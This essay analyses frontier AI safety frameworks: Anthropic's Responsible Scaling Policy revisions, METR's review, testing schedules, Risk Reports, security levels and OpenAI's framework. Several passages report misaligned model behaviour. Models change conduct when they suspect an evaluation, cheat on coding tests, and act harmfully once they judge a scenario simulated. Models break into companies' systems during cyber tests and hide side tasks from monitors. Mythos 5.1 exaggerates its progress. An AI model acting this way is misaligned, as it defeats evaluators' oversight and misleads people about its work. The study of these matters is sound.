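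Once the research tasks could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tooling, was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a week-long task with unclear goals and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or twice the output.

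Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in its note of February 10, writing that ruling out the threshold now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already planned for this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by deciding to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold. Anthropic (2025) was a pilot report on the older Opus 4, finished in October 2025 and reviewed by METR and an internal team. These reports were close to the written case that crossing the threshold would have required, so it mattered less whether a model had crossed it.

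### METR's review of the argument

METR reviewed the automated-research section of the February Risk Report and published its assessment in May. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it did not think Anthropic had shown this. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR agreed because of what it learned after the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research.

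Many of METR's objections concerned the survey. The sample of sixteen people was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* expected Anthropic to correct this by clarifying that one person had never directly answered the question.

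That leaves at most 15 people who said no. If they were a random sample of the technical staff, and 18 percent of all technical staff would have said yes, the chance of all 15 saying no would be 0.82^15, or about 5 percent. So the survey can't rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that almost a fifth of the staff disagreed. One miscounted answer hardly changes this, but it shows how few people the argument rested on.

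METR's other main objection was to the reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from automating all of the company's research. The survey is relevant to that claim, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole team. But a company can speed up a great deal without replacing anyone, and METR thought the report overlooked this possibility. The staff's own estimates of doubled productivity don't imply doubled progress, as the arithmetic of the threshold shows, but they do suggest a speedup and are hard to reconcile with looking only for full automation.

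Later surveys did not resolve the problem. Staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview, released in April, made them about four times as productive, while Anthropic estimated that it less than doubled the pace of overall progress. METR suspects the fourfold figure was too high.

### A harder test, and the return to judgment

By August, Anthropic had built a harder test called CoBench. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and asks it to find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent.

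According to thezvi, the August Risk Report gave CoBench scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, and 62.8 percent for an unreleased model called Model 2. All three are well short of 85 percent. CoBench's advantage over the older tests is that its problems are real and private. But like every test for ruling out a capability, it can't confirm one. Finding faults is only part of research, and a model that scored 90 percent might still be poor at deciding what to work on.

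The distance from 62.8 percent to 85 is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably and the score covers only the harder ones. The order of the models is slightly odd too. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, and in September Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests this may be because Mythos 5.1 carries out shorter investigations. A test that can misorder two neighbouring models can still show that both are far from the threshold, but it will be much less useful once they get close.

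In August the company concluded that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quoted it as saying "we are less confident in this assessment". Its most concrete tests were no longer informative, and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". thezvi doubts that these terms have strict definitions, which makes it hard to say how much worse "low" is than "very low".

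For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did not run the older automated research tests. The most important factor in its assessment was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them. It often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished and ignored key instructions. The company judged the pace of progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a margin of error from 158.2 to 169.0 that includes the scores of Opus 5 (160.7) and Mythos 5 (159.5).

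METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release and reached a similar view. It was impressed by how well the model sped up the training of a small language model, where progress is easy to measure. On open-ended research and conceptual arguments, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. This check was only partly independent, because METR worked mainly from benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview that Anthropic provided.

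Daily use is probably better evidence than any single score, because people who work with a model for weeks see failures that no test designer thought of. But outsiders can't reproduce this evidence, and the judges work for the company that wants to release the model. Impressions also arrive late. Anthropic warned on September 1 that it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration. Ten weeks later it reported, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold, which two years of testing had failed to settle.

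### Models that suspect a test

When a company can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, it has to argue that the model behaves well. It collects evidence by putting the model in situations where it could misbehave. This works only if the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in the tests.

The latest figures come from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 2, 2026. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have been sure it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test can still behave as it otherwise would.

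Some models do change their behaviour, though. thezvi describes an experiment in Anthropic's August report in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model cheated often on one coding test, but much less when the researchers presented the same test as a check for cheating. In that case, its reasoning often included the point that honesty was the desired behaviour. The version without this training cheated at about the same rate either way.

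A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it believes someone is checking, but suspicion can also make it behave worse if it believes nothing is at stake. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recreated the situations in simulation. In the recreations, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results mean for the real world.

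A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a safe model never misbehaves in a test, and a dangerous one misbehaves in 80 percent of test scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test. A clean result is then five times as likely from the safe model (100 percent against 20), so it is good evidence of safety. Now suppose the dangerous model suspects a test 96 percent of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It will produce a clean result in 96.8 percent of scenarios, so one clean result is almost no evidence of safety. Testers would need about 50 clean results in a row to get as much evidence as one gave before.

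This case is pessimistic because it assumes that a dangerous model always hides its dangerous behavior when it suspects a test, but it does help with a disagreement between Anthropic and thezvi. In August, Anthropic argued that awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessments of how models behave. That holds in the calculation, because enough tests can make up for the loss. thezvi replies that awareness undermines the assessments far more when the model is dangerous, which is the case they exist to catch. The 50 clean results are also much weaker evidence if the scenarios resemble one another, because a model that recognizes one as a test will probably recognize the rest.

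A company can try to get around the problem by monitoring models in real use, usually by having a second AI system review the first one's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in their written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

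Real incidents have already counted for more than tests in at least one risk rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the break-ins. The company believed its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain. That seems right, though it also means the assessments had not prepared the company for what its models did.

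### Acting on doubt, and what it costs

Anthropic's policy in biology has been to apply safeguards when in doubt, as it did with Opus 4. It has since done something similar for novel weapons. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have tighter restrictions on research that could serve both medicine and weapons, although the company judged both models to be below the novel weapons threshold. The case for this approach is that unnecessary safeguards on Opus 4 would have cost Anthropic some money and blocked some legitimate requests, while leaving them off a dangerous model could have led to a great many deaths.

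Activating safeguards before knowing whether a threshold was crossed is practical only if a company can accept that they may prove unnecessary. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, but that this may not hold for higher levels. The more expensive a safeguard is, the more a company will want to be sure the threshold was crossed before adopting it, and the evidence so far suggests that evaluations won't settle that question in time.

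Applying safeguards as a precaution also removes some of the reason to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now says it may spend less time discussing that question if the necessary safeguards are already running. This is sensible for its own models, since the answer would change nothing. But if Anthropic has stopped trying to establish whether a model crossed the threshold, it can hardly use the crossing to persuade other companies and governments.

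Anthropic's doubt about whether its own model had crossed a threshold was enough to make it protect the model, but Anthropic has acknowledged that such doubt made "a weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to do the same. In the trial of Opus 4, the result was 2.53, and Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A competitor with the same result could have pointed out that 2.53 is less than 2.8 and released its model without further protection.

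Uncertainty about a catastrophe can itself be a reason to act, though, and governments regulate plenty of dangers they can't measure precisely. Some other companies added biological weapons classifiers similar to Anthropic's without waiting for a decisive trial. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, and a clearer result might not have overcome that. The ambiguity made Anthropic's case harder to argue, but it is hard to know how many people a definite answer would have persuaded.

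## When models are tested and when results are reported

Even a conclusive test comes too late if the model has already passed the danger point. The early frameworks assumed that staff could test about as fast as models improved, but faster progress has strained that assumption. They also treated public release as the moment that mattered to outsiders, who would mostly learn about a model's tests from its system card. Models that companies keep for their own use have undermined that assumption.

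### The 2023 schedule

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic said it tested for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Its first policy committed it to testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run.

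A model that is safely below the danger point at one test can be well past it by the next. The sixfold buffer was meant to prevent this by making the tests trigger early. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that just missed the trigger at one test would still be below the danger point at the next. Training could continue while staff ran the tests.

If a test triggered and the stricter security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and analyse the risk. If the analysis showed that the test had been overcautious, staff could write a new one and amend the policy before resuming. If a model had already passed the next safety level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

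### How much time the buffer gave

Anthropic expressed the buffer as a multiple of effective compute, but safeguards take weeks or months to build. Converting the buffer into time depends on how fast effective compute grows. This example assumes 9-fold growth a year, the illustrative figure Anthropic uses to explain its automated-research threshold. Because growth compounds, a 4-fold rise takes 12 × log 4 / log 9 months, or about 7.6 months, and a 6-fold rise takes about 9.8 months.

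Suppose a model scores just below the trigger on January 1. The next compute-based test falls due in mid-August, after fourfold growth. The buffer runs out at sixfold growth, and the model reaches that danger point in late October. That leaves about 2.2 months to run the tests, interpret them and either install safeguards or stop training. If progress doubled, to 81-fold growth a year in this example, the times to the test and to the danger point would halve, and so would the gap between them.

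| Illustrative growth in effective compute | 9-fold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the next test (4-fold) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to the danger point (6-fold) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left to test and respond | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

This is the worst case. If staff test a model exactly when it reaches the trigger, the whole buffer remains. The three-month tests would also help, provided they included the newest model in training. They would leave at least 6.8 months in the slower example and at least 1.9 months in the faster one.

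Testing uses up part of the time, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says that staff should ideally finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month. If they take a month, about five weeks of the 2.2 months remain for the response, or about three days of the 1.1 months.

When a trigger is based on effective compute, faster progress makes tests more frequent, but the people who run the tests and build the safeguards don't work any faster. The schedule therefore depended on progress staying slow enough for them to keep up, a condition that Anthropic did not state. This condition would be hardest to meet once AI was speeding up AI research, when early warning would be most valuable.

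### Six months instead of three

The schedule was already causing trouble in 2024, long before progress came close to the faster rate. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. When it finished one round three days late, it said the extra time had allowed better elicitation. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

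The reasoning is sound, because if testers fail to bring out a model's ability, repeating the same test four times a year won't reveal it. The drawback is that improvements made after a model's main training can build up for up to three more months without a full assessment.

That drawback has probably grown since. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic ran a preliminary check first, then a full assessment only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements was enough to qualify. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect, so six months of minor adjustments counted the same as six months of major advances.

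In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during the main training run, so a jump in capability that came from later training might not set off the fourfold trigger. The six-month limit would then be the only automatic trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time, but would first have to notice that something important had changed.

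### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer in the same revision because it could not predict capabilities well enough to set one.

Suppose a model solves 30 percent of a set of laboratory problems, and staff want to know whether a model with six times the effective compute would be dangerous. They would have to predict the larger model's score, which might be 45 percent or 80. They would also have to know which score indicates real danger, although no dangerous model has yet been tested. If either estimate is wrong, a safety buffer meant to be sixfold could be only twofold without anyone realising.

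Anthropic replaced the number with informal forecasts. At each full assessment, staff estimated how much elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks at the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit it to less than the usual fourfold rise until ASL-3 measures were in place.

An informal forecast is more honest than a precise figure that staff can't justify. But switching to one removed the only number outsiders could use to work out how much warning Anthropic was trying to give itself, as in the 2.2-month calculation.

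Anthropic could have kept a rough margin by using easy tests, which trigger early even if nobody knows how early. Such tests would no longer help much in biology, where models now pass most of them. In 2024 the company judged that losing the buffer posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

### Less time before each release

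OpenAI faced the same pressure before a launch. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The newspaper also reported criticism that some tests used checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model, rather than the version customers received. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models.

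OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework within days of that report, and automated testing is central to the new version. The company said it could now release better models more often than ever, so it needed faster evaluations. Its slower "deep dives" also serve as periodic checks that the automated tests are still reliable.

Automation can help with part of the problem. A computer can run thousands of questions overnight, and a company can reuse its tests instead of designing new ones for each launch. But testers also need time to learn how a new model works and what brings out its best performance, and automation helps less with this. OpenAI itself treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, and a shorter round is likely to underestimate that by more.

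The criticism about checkpoints is harder to judge because its validity depends on whether training after the test made the model more capable. If that training made only minor refinements, the earlier result still holds.

OpenAI's rules cover an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but the company may not discover such an increase unless it tests the update. Repeating the automated tests on the final version would take little effort, and it would give outsiders more reason to accept that two versions are basically identical.

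In 2023, Anthropic warned of a related problem, that a model tested in the middle of training might do worse because it had not yet been fine-tuned. The company planned to fine-tune such models before testing them and relied on the sixfold buffer to cover the remaining error. When it dropped the buffer, it also lost its protection against that error.

### From system cards to Risk Reports

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to publish evaluation results "after model deployment where possible". This works well for a company that releases each model soon after building it. If a company keeps a model for itself, though, there may never be a release to prompt a system card, even while its staff use the model to write code and train successors.

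Anthropic has such a model, Model 2. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement is smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal tasks, or may consider it too dangerous to release or too likely to help competitors. If danger is the reason, reporting only on released models would give the public less information about the more dangerous ones.

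The public learned about Model 2 from a Risk Report. When it introduced these reports in February 2026, Anthropic said it was building on a document from May 2025 about its ASL-3 safeguards, which had been useful both inside the company and for explaining the risks to outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the current timetable:

- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model.
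- Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.
- If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis.
- If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis.

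A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal models that Anthropic has determined pose significantly greater risks of these two kinds than the models in an earlier report. An internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is always included. The policy no longer has a compute-based trigger for tests. Anthropic now sets deadlines for explaining the risks but leaves itself more freedom over when to gather the evidence for those explanations.

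In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcome the inclusion of internal models because a model can be dangerous before release. They also value that Anthropic has to explain why it decided to go ahead, which they say no other frontier company does in a structured way. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still largely reports on itself. That matters for the timetable too, since Anthropic decides whether an internal model is risky enough to include.

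### How old the information can be

Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 because it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, and its writers could not do that while also adding every recent change at short notice. Its experience with the 2025 pilot report on Opus 4 supports this. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for that report on August 20 and finished the text 67 days later, on October 26. A 30-day limit is less than half that, and thezvi put the length of the August 2026 report at 186 pages.

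Anthropic used the whole allowance for the August report, publishing it on August 14 with coverage up to July 15, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, so the report did not have to include it. thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. At the illustrative rate of 9-fold a year, effective compute grows about 1.2-fold in a month, and at 81-fold a year it grows about 1.4-fold. The delay makes the report less current, but that loss is modest if the extra time makes the report more careful.

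The 30-day rule for internal models can allow a much longer delay. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, which may be long after staff began using it, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Suppose staff start using a model the day after a report's coverage date. That report comes out a month later without covering the model, and the next one may follow six months after that. If Anthropic recognises the extra risk only while writing the second report, the public finds out about seven months after the model went into use. In that time, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold at the slower illustrative rate and 13-fold at the faster one. The 13-fold increase is more than twice the old buffer.

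Outside review adds more time. When the policy requires it, Anthropic must give reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and the trust look at a report, but it has not yet made this a rule. METR's assessment of the automated-research section of the February 2026 report appeared in May. By then, Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview and written a separate report on that model's risk of harmful autonomous actions.

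### Review before internal use

None of these deadlines requires Anthropic to publish anything before its staff start using a model. If it begins using a high-risk model internally between reports, it explains in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. The only advance check Anthropic names is that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, and it doesn't define "relevant".

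OpenAI's written rule is stricter. It requires testing before deployment even for agents used only internally, if they are significant and substantially advance the frontier of capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. But it promises to publish results only for "major deployments", so it could test an internal agent without publishing the results.

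A review beforehand would slow down a company's own researchers, who usually want to use a new model as soon as it works. It would also come before the company had learned much from daily use, which has provided some of Anthropic's best evidence. A company could handle both problems by running the automated tests first, then letting a small group use the model under close monitoring before giving it to everyone. That would probably delay wider use by days or weeks, but it would address the risk of harm that a later report can't undo. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released either.

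## Safeguards specified in advance and promised by one company alone

Even with timely test results, Anthropic's first policy could work only if the company could specify the right safeguards before it built the models that needed them, and put them in place whatever other companies did. Anthropic knew the second condition might fail at some later levels, and hoped governments would help by then. Both conditions held fairly well for ASL-3, but not for the levels above it.

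### What it took to build ASL-3

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 deployment measures mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. To do this, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers for users' requests and the model's answers. It switched the protections on in May 2025, before it was sure that any model needed them, and found the cost reasonable. The protections now also include exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls on the model's weights.

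Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, thinks Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without a requirement like this. Deploying a classifier takes work from many departments. Engineers have to build it into the product without making the product slow or expensive, other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and partners that sell access to Claude have to run it too. These people report to different managers and have other priorities. Once the policy made the goal official, the Responsible Scaling Officer could coordinate them. Karnofsky is less sure that this kind of misuse deserved so much effort.

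Karnofsky's account of the security work is more mixed. Anthropic had described ASL-3 in more detail than any higher level, but its staff still disagreed about how much security it required. Some thought it had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met this easier standard even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The weights are huge files, so a low limit makes copying them slow and easier to notice.

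### From lists of safeguards to arguments for safety

In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-3 largely as a list of measures. In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, it moved towards specifying required outcomes. For example, the company had to show that a model could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, but it could choose how.

Suppose a list of required safeguards includes a classifier on every conversation. A developer with a poor classifier would comply, while one that used something better instead would not. Under a rule about outcomes, the second developer would comply and the first would not. Anthropic's move from a list to such a rule therefore made its requirement more sensible but somewhat harder to check, because anyone with access can see whether a classifier is running, whereas deciding whether a model is robust enough takes judgment.

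In version 2.1 of its framework, Anthropic dropped its plan to define each safety level in advance. This removed the assurance that the written safeguards would stay at least one step ahead of the models, so the company could now reach a level before deciding what that level required.

In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped using safety levels to describe what future models would need. Williams and Freund note that the company had come to see detailed requirements for distant capabilities as "overly rigid". Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. For automated research, the argument has to cover users backed by the most powerful states and malicious employees with the highest level of access. Anthropic expects this to require controls that even a company's chief executive cannot bypass.

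Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a set of concrete protections because it understands them and already runs them. For higher levels, it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be necessary. That seems right, and a mistaken list could be worse than none if staff spend years building the wrong things. But if a company argues that its safeguards are adequate instead of following a list, someone has to judge the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks independent bodies should ultimately decide. Karnofsky compares this to the way companies make their case to a drug regulator.

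No such regulator exists for AI, so for now a company mostly judges its own argument. METR's objections to the February 2026 Risk Report show that such an argument can be inadequate even when its conclusion is probably right.

### The security standard that RAND called impossible

Computer security offers the clearest example of a safeguard beyond one company's reach. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a developer can withstand. SL1 protects against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 against top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

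A major intelligence service can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or save an unknown software flaw for one important theft. A company cannot run a counterintelligence agency, and it buys its chips and most of its software from others. It also has to keep using the weights, which sit on many machines that answer customers, surrounded by code that researchers constantly change. Each machine and each code change is a possible way in. Sealing the weights off would remove most of these openings but would also stop much of the company's business. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, which gives an individual company little incentive to try.

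No developer appears close to SL5. Companies don't publish their levels, but in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4.

Anthropic uses RAND's statement about SL5 to illustrate why it might be unable to keep its old promises. But Williams and Freund point out that the standard Anthropic turned from a commitment into a recommendation was roughly SL4. RAND's statement doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. Karnofsky's argument is instead about how long the security work would take and what would happen meanwhile. He says people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought could well happen within two years. He saw no plausible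 way to build that protection in time without a pause, perhaps of several years, or an equally drastic shift of effort into security.

### The argument from collective action

Until version 3.0, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, largely regardless of whether others did the same. It gave up this promise because of a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party can achieve little unless others also act. The argument has five premises:

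- The overall danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
- Some safeguards for more capable models are so demanding that a company could provide them alone only by stopping or drastically slowing its work.
- If a careful company stopped, developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace.
- The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to spread the benefits of AI.
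- Neither competitors nor governments will reliably make everyone stop.

Anthropic concludes that an unconditional promise to stop could leave the world less safe. It concedes that a situation where this would happen "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The first premise is true, but the company's own models add to the total danger, and stopping would remove their share. The argument therefore depends on how much of the company's work would move to competitors, and how much more dangerous it would be there. Suppose competitors' models are twice as dangerous for the same amount of use. If all of the company's customers switch to them, the danger from that use doubles. If half switch, the total danger stays the same, and if fewer than half switch, the pause makes the world safer. If competitors' models are no more dangerous, the pause can't increase the danger,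 at least in this simple calculation.

The calculation leaves out safety research, political influence and any change in how fast competitors work. But it shows that the argument holds only for a company that is more careful than those that would replace it. Every company has a reason to believe this about itself, and outsiders have little evidence to check whether it is true.

### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

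Anthropic responded by putting its own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry. Three of its four thresholds show how they differ.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
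| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the remaining risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and improve its alignment assessments and jailbreak testing | A strong argument that neither state-backed users, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe, probably with security around SL4 |

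For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it promises to do certain work, while its recommendation calls for a result. A company could, for example, complete an ambitious security project and still be unable to keep a hostile state out. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, so by its own account the industry now needs protections that Anthropic has not promised to provide on its own.

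Anthropic sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do together. Another is a "regulatory ladder", a set of proposed laws that become stricter as the risk grows. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade its progress publicly.

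Karnofsky thinks such goals may motivate staff better than the old promises did. The jailbreak goal worked because it was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. Preparation for ASL-4 lacked the same urgency because the only options seemed to be long shots and ordinary improvements that would not meet the standard. He compares this to a runner, who does better by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to set a world record. He admits that the new goals carry a weaker penalty for failure, mostly embarrassment and poor performance reviews, and that it isn't yet clear how well they will work.

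### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Under the first policy, according to Williams and Freund, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. In version 2, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have pressed the US government to act.

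Before Version 3, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if other developers did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will add more if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and can adopt it at a similar cost.

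These promises require knowledge that companies rarely have. A developer can't easily inspect a competitor's security, or even know what models the competitor uses internally. If every company waits until it is confident that the others have acted, none will act. Karnofsky expects the clauses to have little effect, good or bad. He thinks they could matter more if companies published evidence of their protections or shared it privately. He did not want stronger wording that might force Anthropic into a costly step that nobody there considered wise.

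In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about competitors, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

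The requirement to announce the change publicly is a real protection, because OpenAI could not use the clause quietly. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is weaker. If the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet it. The limit on those cuts would then depend on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

A careless competitor could also lower OpenAI's standard less noticeably, without OpenAI ever invoking the clause. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision.

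### Objections to giving up the promise

The main worry of Williams and Freund was that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead would get a much weaker reaction. They are less worried about this than others, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. (Whether the company broke its word is a separate question from whether the new policy is better.)

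Karnofsky replies that a pause under current conditions would probably look alarmist. A company reaches the point where it can't show its model is safe long before it can convince others the model is dangerous. If it stops during that period, competitors may take its customers and recruits. He can imagine cases where stopping alone would be right, but he doesn't think anyone can describe them reliably in advance.

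Karnofsky also says that the old promise put pressure on Anthropic's assessments. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the threshold and that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions. The admission is awkward for Anthropic, which makes it more believable. The November report fits his account, since Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold once this no longer required it to pause. But the pressure also suggests that people inside the company took the promise seriously, and the revision removed the promise's influence on them along with the pressure to distort assessments.

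The collective-action argument is a weaker reply to another of Williams and Freund's criticisms, that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have set minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a certain capability. These measures would take few resources and would hardly cause it to fall behind. Karnofsky's general answer is that rigid commitments can tie up effort that would reduce risk more elsewhere, which is a fair objection to staffing quotas but a weak one to board approval.

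Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action can work, Anthropic should press much harder for regulation. Anthropic agrees that effective government involvement is necessary and achievable, but calls it a long-term project. Karnofsky had hoped for faster progress, but he thinks the revised policy at least gives governments the accurate message that companies will not keep the risk low by themselves.

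Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would unilaterally slow its work significantly because of a frontier safety framework. Less than six months later, OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra.

### What OpenAI required at the Critical level

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

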